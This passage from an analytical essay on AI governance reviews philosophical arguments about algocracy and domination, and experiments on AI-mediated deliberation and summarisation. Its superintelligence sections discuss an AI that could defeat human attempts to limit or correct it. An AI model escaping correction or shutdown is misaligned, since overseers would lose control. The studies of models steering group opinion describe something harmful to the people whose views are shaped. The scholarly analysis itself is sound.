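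In the town, the 92 residents who live away from the river might vote to pay for a barrier that protects only the other eight, and they would have done something admirable together. If an algocrat ordered the same barrier, it would protect the eight just as well, but the residents would not have done this admirable thing themselves. Making the algocrat more accurate would not answer this objection, because the objection is about who acts rather than how well they act. The objection doesn't rule out AI advice, since residents who learn from a model how far the water will reach and then vote for the barrier have still made the choice themselves.

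Lechterman describes a similar defence, which holds that people with no voice in making the laws feel alienated from the world those laws create, even if the laws serve them well. He doubts that anyone knows how much weight to give this, since many people might accept some alienation in exchange for much less injustice.

The same doubt applies to Donahue's objection, and it is stronger here because the harm falls unevenly. A chance to act well is also a chance to act badly, and when the 92 vote for the road again, the other eight suffer for the town's moral failure. They could fairly ask why their homes should be put at risk to give their neighbours that chance. The objection is more persuasive when the people who choose would also suffer most of the harm from a wrong choice, or when constitutional rights limit the harm a vote can do.

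### The benevolent master

Non-domination gives critics a reason to reject even an algocrat that never harms anyone. Pettit holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the agent can choose it at will, without having to track the affected people's interests as those people see them.

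This differs in two ways from the more common idea that people are free as long as nobody stops them. A master who lets a slave do anything still dominates the slave, because the master could withdraw that permission at any time. And a law can restrict people without dominating them if they can contest it and force it to reflect their interests.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, such machines "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Under a superintelligence, people would have good reason to flatter it, as dogs try to please whoever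 feeds them.

A defender might say that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's own good, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow says that power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it, whether a friendly AI or a benevolent dictator holds that power.

Sparrow takes more seriously a proposal he associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which citizens decide what they want, like a legislature, and the AI only carries it out, like an executive. He grants that AI can often serve as a tool in this way. But he thinks freedom requires power to be "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must listen and justify themselves, and that citizens who are not convinced must be able to stop them, in the last resort by overthrowing them. A superintelligence might listen and justify itself perfectly, but citizens could not stop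 it if, as most writers on the subject assume, it could defeat any human attempt to limit it. It would then carry out their decisions only for as long as it wanted to.

Sparrow argues that even if designers could guarantee that a superintelligence would always want to do what is good for people, people would remain at its mercy, because it could still do otherwise if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to do otherwise. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and notes that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

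The argument depends heavily on how powerful the AI is. If the town ran an AI executive that the council could switch off and replace with clerks, the AI would not dominate anyone, though the vendor or the council still might. Russell's proposal is therefore reasonable for systems that people can still stop, provided that people keep enough skilled staff to manage without the systems. Sparrow also allows that people might sometimes be right to accept the status of pets, so even he thinks very large benefits could outweigh freedom.

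### Rost's six tests

Rost examines a milder arrangement than an algocrat with unlimited power. A superintelligent system would govern one specified domain, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Existing governments would keep all their other powers, could suspend or dissolve the system, and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost even assumes that the system tries to do its job. The arrangement is inadequate if it fails any one of six tests.

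| Test | What it asks | Result | What a solution needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure | New theory |
| Non-domination | Can citizens contest and control it? | Structural failure | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot handle? | Structural failure | Institutional design |
| Resilience | Can government still function if it fails? | Structural failure | Institutional design |
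| Accountability | Does it explain itself and face consequences? | Failure that depends on present technology | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that depends on present technology, though Rost calls this contested | Technical progress |

A structural failure comes from the gap in ability, not from any particular version of the system. Subsidiarity fails because a successful system's mandate would keep growing. Legislatures would give it more work, crises would become excuses for exceeding its limits, and the boundaries between domains are vague. Rost thinks independent reviewers with the power to enforce those limits could help. Existing safeguards are weak even against human institutions. In 2012, twelve national parliaments used a formal procedure to object that a proposed European Union law violated subsidiarity. The European Commission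 withdrew the proposal, but said it did so for lack of political support, not because it accepted the objection.

Resilience fails because everything depends on one system, so Rost suggests using several that check one another. These might not be independent, since systems from one developer could share the same faults.

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools might fix, from incomprehensibility, where people could inspect every step and still be unable to follow it. If opacity is the only obstacle, this failure is a technical problem too. Otherwise, philosophers would have to explain what it means to justify a decision to people who cannot understand the justification. Non-domination raises a similar puzzle, because a domineering institution can normally be reformed, but no reform removes a difference in intelligence.

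Corrigibility has its own paradox, because people would be asking a system to accept limits it could escape. Rome managed something like this with its emergency dictators. Cincinnatus took full power in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But the people around him expected him to step down and could punish him if he did not. Rost leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence would reason its way to accepting correction.

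### Why the checks would fail together

Existing institutions can survive one weak check because other checks make up for it. A central bank may say little about its reasoning, but legislators can question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. Rost observes that these safeguards all depend on overseers who can judge the institution's work for themselves. If overseers lose that ability, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination weaken together, because citizens can no longer assess the system's reasons, evaluate its performance or tell which decisions to contest.

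Shared errors weaken these checks just as they weaken a vote by delegates that all run on one model. Suppose three bodies review each decision, and each misses one bad decision in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one bad decision in a thousand. If they all rely on the same limited understanding of the system, they may all miss the same one in ten. A fourth body would not help unless it understood something the other three did not.

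Rost considers the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions vary in how well they do on the same tests, with central banks largely passing on accountability and sentencing algorithms partly failing on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can tell institutions apart, but it won't persuade someone who thinks only results matter and never accepted the tests for legitimacy and non-domination, because that person needs an argument about results.

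### Who decides what counts as a good result?

Judging by results requires a standard for good results and a way to notice when a system falls short of it. Suppose the town's AI system correctly predicts that repairing the road would save each of the 100 residents £400 a year, or £40,000 in all. The barrier would spare each of the eight riverside residents £4,000 of damage, or £32,000 in all. A system built to maximise total savings would choose the road, while one built to prevent the worst individual losses would choose the barrier. Both could have a perfect record by their own standards, so their accuracy wouldn't show which governs better.

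Perhaps moral questions have correct answers that a sufficiently wise system could find. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that defenders of democracy make a similar assumption when they apply Condorcet's jury theorem to moral questions, because the theorem requires a correct answer. The assumption is not absurd: as Estlund says, anyone who thinks gender discrimination is unjust already accepts at least one moral truth. But Schuster and Kilov's *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats the moral correctness of an AI system's decisions and their political legitimacy as separate problems, so solving one would not solve the other.

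Checking the answer would also become harder as the system improved. Rost notes that a superintelligent government might change so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it, and that it could influence the measures people used to judge it. It might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still captured what people cared about, and citizens would then have to trust its own assessment of its results.

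They could instead set the objective themselves, leave the means to the AI and revise the objective if the results disappointed them. For example, they might find that a measure of damage to homes leaves out ruined gardens or the months people spent in temporary housing. Someone who cares only about results has good reason to want this power, because it lets people correct mistakes that the designers did not foresee. But whoever can revise the objective still has the most important kind of control over the system. If the designers have that power, their objectives still rule the town, though with better forecasts, while residents who have it must again settle their disagreements about the objective among themselves.

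Rost suggests confining such systems to areas where people can assess the outcomes. Closing the flood gates in time might be one, since residents can see whether their cellars stayed dry. Choosing between the barrier and the library is much less suitable, because residents could agree about every consequence and still disagree about which choice was better.

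## Experiments on whether AI outputs follow the participants

Giving residents a say over an AI system achieves little if the system ignores what they tell it. Several experiments bear on whether outputs depend on what participants contribute, but most mainly measured how much people liked the result, which is weaker evidence. A vendor could write "The council should spend the money carefully and keep residents safe" before reading any comments, and nearly all of the town's 100 voters would probably endorse it. Zaghouani notes that critics of AI mediation often argue that endorsement alone is a poor measure of deliberation, because people must also be able to trace and contest how a text uses what they said.

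Testing who influences an AI's output requires a comparison. Researchers can measure the participants' influence by changing what people contribute and seeing whether the output changes. To measure the designers' influence, they can keep the contributions the same and change the model, the instructions or the objective.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The largest set of experiments concerns the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes and went through the same steps:

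1. Each person writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate statements for the group, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading candidates.
5. The participants rank those candidates themselves, and the same method picks a winner.
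6. Each person writes a critique of the winner.
7. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and the participants rank these too.
8. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose two people in a group of five prefer a statement against lowering the voting age, while the other three each prefer a different one of three almost identical statements in favour. A count of first choices would pick the statement against. The Schulze method would pick one of the statements in favour, because each of them beats the statement against by three to two. Rankings also make exaggeration less useful. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues explain that a system based on the strength of people's preferences may reward anyone who overstates a dislike,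 whereas in a ranking the disliked draft can only come last.

Participants controlled what they wrote, how they ranked the drafts and which version they preferred at the end. The designers set everything else, including the question, the goal of maximising endorsement, the voting rule, the number of rounds and the lack of direct conversation. They also trained the model that predicts rankings. This matters because, when the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the statements' popularity. Revel and Pénigaud point out that language models in such systems both write the options and infer the votes that decide among them. Participants can overrule the predictions only by choosing among the drafts that those predictions shortlisted.

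### Whether critiques changed the statements

The best-known result is a comparison with human mediators. The researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received training, and they earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

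Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and slightly better at capturing the majority's view than those of the human mediators. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Much of the machine's advantage may come from better writing, and a group can prefer a well-written statement without having had more influence on what it says. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional.

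A smaller experiment is better evidence of influence. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time, but they might simply have valued a text they had worked on. The researchers therefore recruited another 245 people, who all wrote critiques, and showed them some revised statements generated with the critiques and some generated without them. Groups ranked the statements based on their critiques higher, even after the researchers controlled for length, so the critiques affected the text in a way the groups wanted. The experiment is close to a comparison of a system with and without public input, except that the machine was given everyone's original opinions in both conditions.

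The experiment withheld all the critiques at once, so it does not show how much effect one person's critique can have. That effect seemed to be very small in Jarrett and colleagues' similar system. The experiment also does not show how much the original opinions mattered. A stricter test would show each group a statement that the machine had written for a different group discussing the same question. If people endorsed it almost as strongly as their own group's statement, their approval would be poor evidence that their opinions had shaped what the machine wrote for them.

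### How minority views fared

To measure the treatment of minorities, Tessler and colleagues converted every opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They then found the direction in this space that separates agreement from disagreement, which gave each text a position on a single scale. They modelled the position of a group's statement as a weighted average:

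statement = w × minority opinions + (1 − w) × majority opinions

The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight w in the first statements was also 0.29. In the revised statements, w rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions are at 1 on the scale and the minority's at −1, this moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28. Probably the first statement leaned towards the majority, the minority objected, and the machine then shifted the statement somewhat towards the minority's view.

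This result counts against the fear that the machine just writes down what most people think. But a position on a scale is a crude measure of representation. The scale accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. A statement can also sit at a fair midpoint because it is vague, or because it softens the majority's claim while leaving out the minority's reason. In the town, "residents have mixed views on flood protection" might score well without mentioning the eight homes that flood. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that the measure is imperfect, because common ground often involves a new framing of the issue that no average of the original opinions would capture.

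The machine's statements also influenced the participants. Groups agreed more after using the machine, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that had begun with a disagreement, and the minority side in 20% to 26%. So opinion tended to move towards the majority, even though minorities gained weight in the text. People may therefore endorse a final statement partly because it moved towards their views and partly because their own views changed.

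This matters most when many groups use the same machine. In 2023 the researchers held an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people, split into groups that all considered the same nine questions. On five questions there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, and support for trying to reduce the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. The same good arguments may have persuaded people in every group, or the model may have pushed every group the same way. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring, but a statement could be slanted by the arguments it includes rather than by the side it takes. Repeating the assembly with a different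 model would test for such a slant more directly.

### What the designers concede

The model behind these results, Chinchilla, dates from 2022, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a current system would write. The 2026 paper is more useful on the system's design, where Tessler and colleagues concede that nothing made the candidate statements diverse except a check for exact duplicates. If none of the 32 drafts mentions the river, even a fair vote among them cannot help the riverside residents.

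The researchers also concede that the predicted rankings will never be perfect and that the errors may favour some people in subtle ways. For example, people over 65 were underrepresented in the training data. The machine worked about as well for the representative assembly as for the other groups, but the researchers call for separate tests on different parts of the population.

Another weakness is that the system assumes people write sincerely. Rankings limit one kind of exaggeration, but someone who uses the machine repeatedly might learn which opinions and critiques change the statement most. Nobody yet knows how people would behave if a statement affected their taxes or home. The paper treats the machine's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject, and says the machine is not intended to produce binding policies on its own.

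The paper calls the voting rule a "transparent lever" because anyone can see how it weighs people's views, but in the experiments only the designers could change it. Participants reported that they had affected the outcome most of the time, but someone who happened to agree with the statement could give the same survey answer as someone who had changed it.

### A slate for people who disagree

The Habermas Machine searches for one statement that a whole group can accept. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a short list of statements, or "slate", so that people who disagree can each find their own view on it.

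Their method uses a language model to predict how a particular person would rate a particular statement, and to write a new statement that a given number of people in a group would all rate as highly as possible. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people, so the process looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate and assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest. It then repeats the search among the remaining 80, and continues until everyone has a statement.

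This procedure guarantees what Fish and colleagues call "balanced justified representation". For *n* people and *k* statements, no group of at least *n/k* people can all rate some alternative statement at θ or higher while each rates their assigned statement below θ. To see why, take *n/k* = 20 and suppose such a group of 20 existed. Consider the round in which the process first set aside one of its members. All 20 were still available, so at least 20 available people rated the alternative at θ or higher. The process picks the statement with the highest 20th rating, so everyone it set aside in that round must have rated their statement at θ or higher. That includes the member of the group, which contradicts the assumption.

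The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, but it assumes that the model answers both kinds of question perfectly. In practice, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and it ordered pairs of predicted ratings correctly 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o was also poor at identifying people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers added a separate step that sorts people into clusters.

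An August 2024 experiment tested the method on abortion, where a single consensus statement would be hard to find. One hundred US residents answered questions about their views at length, and the process turned their answers into five statements. A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements. Of these, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well".

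This is strong evidence that the slate covered the range of American opinion, but much weaker evidence of control, because none of the 84 had contributed to the slate. The researchers also matched people to statements after collecting the ratings, making the average rating as high as possible while giving each statement 20 people. That is a reasonable way to test coverage, but it means a person needed to like only one of the five statements. People's average rating across all the statements they saw was 2.74, a little below "well".

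GPT-4o was probably trained on thousands of arguments about abortion, so it might have produced a similar slate without the survey. Before giving GPT-4o any answers, the researchers had used it to generate five typical American views for the first sample to rate. They could have measured how much the 100 people's answers improved the slate by showing those five views to the second sample.

The researchers compared two methods on the same answers. GPT-4o, given everyone's text and simply asked for five representative statements, produced a slate on which 78 people chose one of the top two ratings, compared with 84 for the full process. The researchers then looked for groups whose members would all have been better served, at some rating level, by a statement from the other slate. It takes a group of 20 to break the guarantee, and the largest such group had five members for the full process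 and nine for the simple request. The full process did somewhat better, but people liked the results of the simple request nearly as much.

Participants in the first sample could change the input text and the ratings that helped GPT-4o predict their preferences. The designers chose the subject, the survey questions, the number of statements and the principle that each statement should represent an equal share of people. To give participants more power when the stakes are high, Fish and colleagues suggest having people vote on statements written by other participants alongside the slate. The authority would adopt the slate only if none of those statements exposed a breach of the guarantee, so a group that the model had overlooked could block the slate by writing a better statement.

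Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel to the earlier paper, relax the assumption of perfect answers. They prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. A group may then need to be larger, or much less satisfied, than it would with perfect answers for the guarantee to cover it. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so a group's claim depends on how many words its statement needs. If the town's digest could run to 100 words, the eight riverside residents would have a claim to eight of them, enough for "Our cellars flood, please build the barrier." They had no claim when the digest was limited to five statements. Whoever sets the word limit still decides how small a group can be and have its statement included. The sequel's method outperformed four alternatives on drug reviews and on a Pol.is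 discussion, again using GPT-4o.

### A policy trained to win votes

People's votes had a more direct effect in an earlier experiment. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to divide money among the players of an online game in whatever way would win the most votes. The system produced a rule for dividing the money rather than a statement, and it was not a language model.

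Four players each received some coins in every round and decided how many to put into a common fund. One player always received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule then shared it out. After ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, the players voted on which they would rather play again. A rule that received three of the four votes had a 75% chance of governing the final rounds, in which players could earn more money.

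The AI's rule competed against three rules based on familiar ideas of fairness. Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 4 each and contribute all of them. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richest player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
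| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The equal-shares rule let people keep their coins and still receive a share of what others contributed, so contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encouraged contributions but preserved the original inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule gave the richest player little reason to contribute, which left less for everyone.

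Koster and colleagues first recorded how thousands of people played and voted, and trained simulated players to imitate them. The AI then tested rules on the simulated players and adjusted the rules to gain votes. The resulting rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Among new human players, it won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule.

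The researchers also tested whether the data about human behaviour had made a difference. They trained a second rule in the same way, except that the simulated players contributed whatever would earn them the most money. With unequal starting amounts, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which hurt the poorer players too, and 57.2% of people overall preferred the rule based on human play. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules performed almost identically. How people played therefore shaped the rule in some conditions but hardly mattered in others. Both rules were trained with the same model of how humans vote, so the comparison does not test the effect of the voting data.

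Players could choose how much to contribute and which of two rules they preferred, but they could not propose a third rule or change the growth rate or starting amounts. In another test, 61 former players received about an hour of training and then divided the fund themselves, earning £2 for each vote they won. The AI's rule received 63.3% of the votes against theirs. These former players could act as designers, but only within the same game and with the same goal of winning votes.

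Koster and colleagues reject the idea of an "AI government" and want people to make the final decision about any policy the method discovers. They write that "humans retain control in part by specifying the competitors". In this study those humans were the researchers, who chose the family of rules from which the rivals came and trained the AI to beat the strongest rival. A rule can win every vote because it is good or because nobody entered a better one, so whoever chooses the competitors has much of the power to choose the winner. The researchers also chose majority support as the objective. They acknowledge that this could harm minorities, and that designers could add protections to the objective without a vote.

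Training a system to win votes can also lead it to influence the voters' behaviour. *Deep mechanism design*, a later account of the work, reports that when everyone started with the same amount, the AI rewarded contributions more generously than the libertarian rule did, presumably because players then learned sooner that contributing paid off. Everyone benefited in this case, although the players had not asked the AI to teach them this.

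### Who disappears from a summary

Cities are more likely to use AI to summarise comments than to divide money or run simulated elections. Lazar and Manuali observe that summarising involves selecting some views and merging others, so in the extreme case it becomes a way of making a decision. They also found few published results on how well language models summarise government consultations.

The most thorough test of models from 2025 is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). It collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, including tariffs and tipping, and gave the same opinions to 18 models to summarize, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants supplied only the opinions, while the researchers chose the questions, the models, the instructions and the standards for a good summary.

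Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary for how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it would suit policymakers. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by all 18 models. The models' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 out of 1. Scores rose with the number of opinions up to about 100, then levelled off. Summaries for narrower questions tended to score higher because people's answers were more alike. An authority can therefore make its summaries look more representative by asking a narrower question.

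All the models represented minority views less well. For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries scored lower for those who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI was changing people's lives. The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as the argument that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Most models' summaries also scored lower for these opinions, by an average of 0.03 to 0.04. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the difference was 0.001 to 0.002.

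The groups the two methods identified overlapped by less than 10%. Many of those who felt they were in a minority had written fairly ordinary opinions, often with a lot of uncertainty, while people with unusual arguments often did not realise this. An authority that asked residents whether the digest had missed them would therefore hear from only some of those it had missed.

These gaps are small and the scoring was rough. The scoring model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is modest, though much better than the best general-purpose model's correlation of about 0.20. The scoring model may also give unusual opinions lower scores whatever the summary contains. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because two ways of defining a minority led to the same conclusion. The study's results section reports no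 meaningful effect of comment order on the summary, although its introduction mentions such a bias and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites the study as evidence of it.

A summary can also keep a point but change its meaning. For example, "Build the barrier, but only if my rent stays the same" could become "residents support the barrier". A score for how well a summary represents an opinion might fall slightly, but it would not show whether the summary had distorted the opinion or left part of it out. Gudiño-Rosero's defence against hidden instructions offers some indirect evidence of such distortion, since it altered some group statements that nobody had attacked. Automated checks may miss these changes. Zaghouani cites a benchmark with 2,000 expert evaluations, in which AI judges overrated models' answers and disagreed sharply with people about individual passages.

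Most evidence on political slant comes from social media posts that AI has edited or written. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measures how far language models shift the opinion in a post when they improve a person's draft or write the post themselves. It compares several models, including the recent gpt-5.6-luna, topic by topic. The size of any slant may be different when a model summarises 300 comments instead of rewriting one person's post. The risk is similar, though, because a single model's slant would push every comment in the same direction.

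### Changing the system while the input stays the same

A council's choice among the 18 models could matter a great deal to residents even though the models have similar scores, because two summaries can have the same average score and leave out different people. One summary might omit the riverside residents, and another might omit the parents who want a library.

Comparing individual models can show differences that averages hide. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) tested three older models that proposed compromises and revised them in response to people's feedback. On climate change, ChatGPT 4.0 stayed closest to what participants had first said, which seemed to help it reach agreement faster, and AI21 Jamba moved furthest away. The study measured closeness by similarity of wording, which the paper calls an incomplete measure of agreement. Because people reacted to each proposal, the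 models received different input after the first round.

Newer and larger models do not necessarily follow participants better. When Tessler and colleagues replaced their specially trained Chinchilla models with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that received only written instructions, the older system performed better. They attribute this to its training on people's actual rankings. A council that upgraded to the newest chatbot might get smoother prose that reflects residents' wishes less accurately. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now out of date, so the result may not hold for current models, but it is a reason to test each replacement.

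Changing the objective can have a larger effect than changing the model. In Habermolt's comparison of methods, for example, the delegates' opinions stayed the same, but the statement was more practical or more representative depending on the designers' instructions and procedure.

To measure each side's influence over one system, an auditor would need to vary the comments and the system together. Zaghouani proposes part of this test, in which software removes a contribution, regenerates the passage it may have influenced and measures the change. Removing only one comment at a time could mislead, because if eight people complain about flooding, the digest may look the same after any one complaint is removed. The auditor should therefore also remove all eight at once. Each run should be repeated several times.

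Suppose the auditor does this for the town. With all 300 comments, the vendor's model mentions flooding in 18 of 20 digests. Without the eight riverside comments, it mentions flooding in one of 20, so those residents influence the result. When the auditor restores their comments and switches to a different model, six of 20 digests mention flooding. The residents still have some influence, but whoever chooses the model determines how much.

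## Giving the public a say over the design itself

If switching models can change how often a digest mentions flooding, residents who supply only the comments control a small part of the result. One answer is to let the public also choose the model, the data, the objective and everything else that designers now decide. Bachmann and colleagues propose this as a complement to their formal test of public influence, which takes the finished system as given. They argue that almost every stage of building an AI system involves choices that affect the public, that a handful of people usually make these choices, and that social choice theory already has voting methods for most of them.

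### Eight points at which designers choose

| Decision point | What the public could decide | A question for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether to use AI for this purpose at all | Should software read residents' comments? |
| Data | What the system learns from, and how anyone may collect it | May it learn from residents' social media posts? |
| Labels | Which labels to use, who applies them and how to settle disagreements | Does "fix the drains" count as a comment about flooding? |
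| Architecture | How to trade capability against energy use or ease of explanation | Is a weaker model that auditors can inspect good enough? |
| Training objective | What the system should get better at, and how to measure it | Should it find common themes or every distinct concern? |
| Fine-tuning | Which values should guide its answers | May it soften an angry complaint? |
| Deployment | Whether the finished system meets the agreed standard | Did the trial digests leave out too much? |
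| Behaviour in use | Which sources it consults, and which principle wins in a conflict | May it check a complaint against flood maps? |

The council controls some of these choices, such as whether to use AI and when to switch it on. But the developer chose the data, labels and architecture of its general-purpose model long before the town bought it. A single town can vote to reject the model but cannot change it. Bachmann and colleagues leave monitoring and audits after deployment to wider forms of governance, and they have not tested their proposals with real participants.

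### What people would vote on

Bachmann and colleagues prefer a conditional vote to a simple yes-or-no authorisation. Before development begins, people vote on what a system must achieve for them to accept it. In the first of two decisions, they choose a few measures from a longer list, such as accuracy, cost and the share of concerns that a digest omits. They use multi-winner voting, which selects several options at once and can ensure that each large group gets a measure it cares about.

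They then set a threshold for each measure, for which Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the median. Suppose five residents name 1%, 2%, 5%, 5% and 10% as the largest share of concerns that a digest may omit. The median is 5%. If the last resident says 100% instead to loosen the rule, the average jumps from 4.6% to 22.6%, but the median stays at 5%. Nobody has yet worked out a good method for choosing the measures and thresholds together. Bachmann and colleagues also want a fresh authorisation for each new use of a system, so a town that approved software for summarising comments would have to authorise it again before using it to screen benefit claims.

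People would vote on the mixture of training data, since nobody can have a view on billions of separate documents. Each person would divide 100% among types of material, and a "portioning" rule would combine the answers. Suppose 60 residents want 80% official reports and 20% residents' letters, while the other 40 want 30% reports and 70% letters. A majority vote would adopt the first mixture. Averaging, one simple portioning rule, gives 60% reports and 40% letters, so the smaller group still affects the result. People could also vote to exclude whole types of data. Privacy law such as the European Union's GDPR mainly lets individuals decide about their own data, whereas this vote would let them decide together what a system may learn from.

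The third case is fine-tuning, the stage at which a developer adjusts a trained model's behaviour. Residents would vote on principles, such as "be impartial" or "protect free speech", and the winners would become the model's written rules. If 60 residents approve one set of ten principles and 40 approve a completely different ten, a rule that picks the ten most popular would select only the first set. A proportional rule would select six principles from the first set and four from the second. That is fairer, but the ten principles may contradict one another. Members of a proportionally elected council can bargain over their differences, whereas conflicts between principles would be left to the model to resolve.

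### When consultation becomes power

All these votes could be purely advisory. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) therefore offers a scale of "Democracy Levels", modelled partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The scale shows how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process when it could decide alone.

| Level | Who has the power | Instructions for the town's digest |
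|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority decides alone | The council writes them |
| L1 | The public informs the authority, which interprets the advice as it wishes | Residents ask for every concern to appear, and the council considers it |
| L2 | The public specifies a decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria set in advance | Residents write the instructions, and the council can veto them only on grounds it has already published |
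| L3 | The public's decision binds the authority if it is feasible, lawful and within the agreed remit | The council must use the residents' instructions |
| L4 | Binding processes also start automatically when a stated condition is met | Any change of model triggers a new vote |
| L5 | Democratic institutions that check one another also decide when and how such processes run | Residents' bodies choose what triggers a vote and how to hold it |

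Whether the public has gained power depends on what the authority can do when it dislikes the result. At L1, it can do something else, however many people took part. At L2, it has to follow a procedure set in advance, so the public has gained some power. But if the published grounds for a veto include "the council disagrees", residents have gained almost nothing over L1. L5 goes furthest towards answering the regress about who designs the process, because people can change the process itself.

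A process can reach a high level without being democratic in other respects. Meta's Oversight Board makes regular binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Its broader policy advice is only L1. They therefore add a checklist that includes whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can legally bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process. They warn that moving up the levels with a poor process can bind an authority to a bad decision.

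The levels also apply to one area of decisions at a time. A vendor could give residents L4 power over the colour of its website but only L0 power over what the digest includes. Anyone who calls a system "democratic" should therefore say which decisions the public makes.

### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented attempt to let the public write a model's principles took place in 2023, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a method called Constitutional AI. In this method, developers write a list of principles, the "constitution". During training, an AI model compares pairs of answers and favours the one that better fits a principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as more transparent than training on the opaque choices of crowdworkers, because the public can read and debate the principles.

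Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to test whether the public could write the principles a language model is trained to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Five of the paper's seven authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative in age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

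Participants used a modified version of Pol.is, where they had to vote on 30 statements before adding any of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they judged nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275.

To choose among these, they used a form of bridging. The software sorted participants into two opinion groups, A and B, one nearly twice the size of the other, and scored each statement *s* as follows:

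score(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

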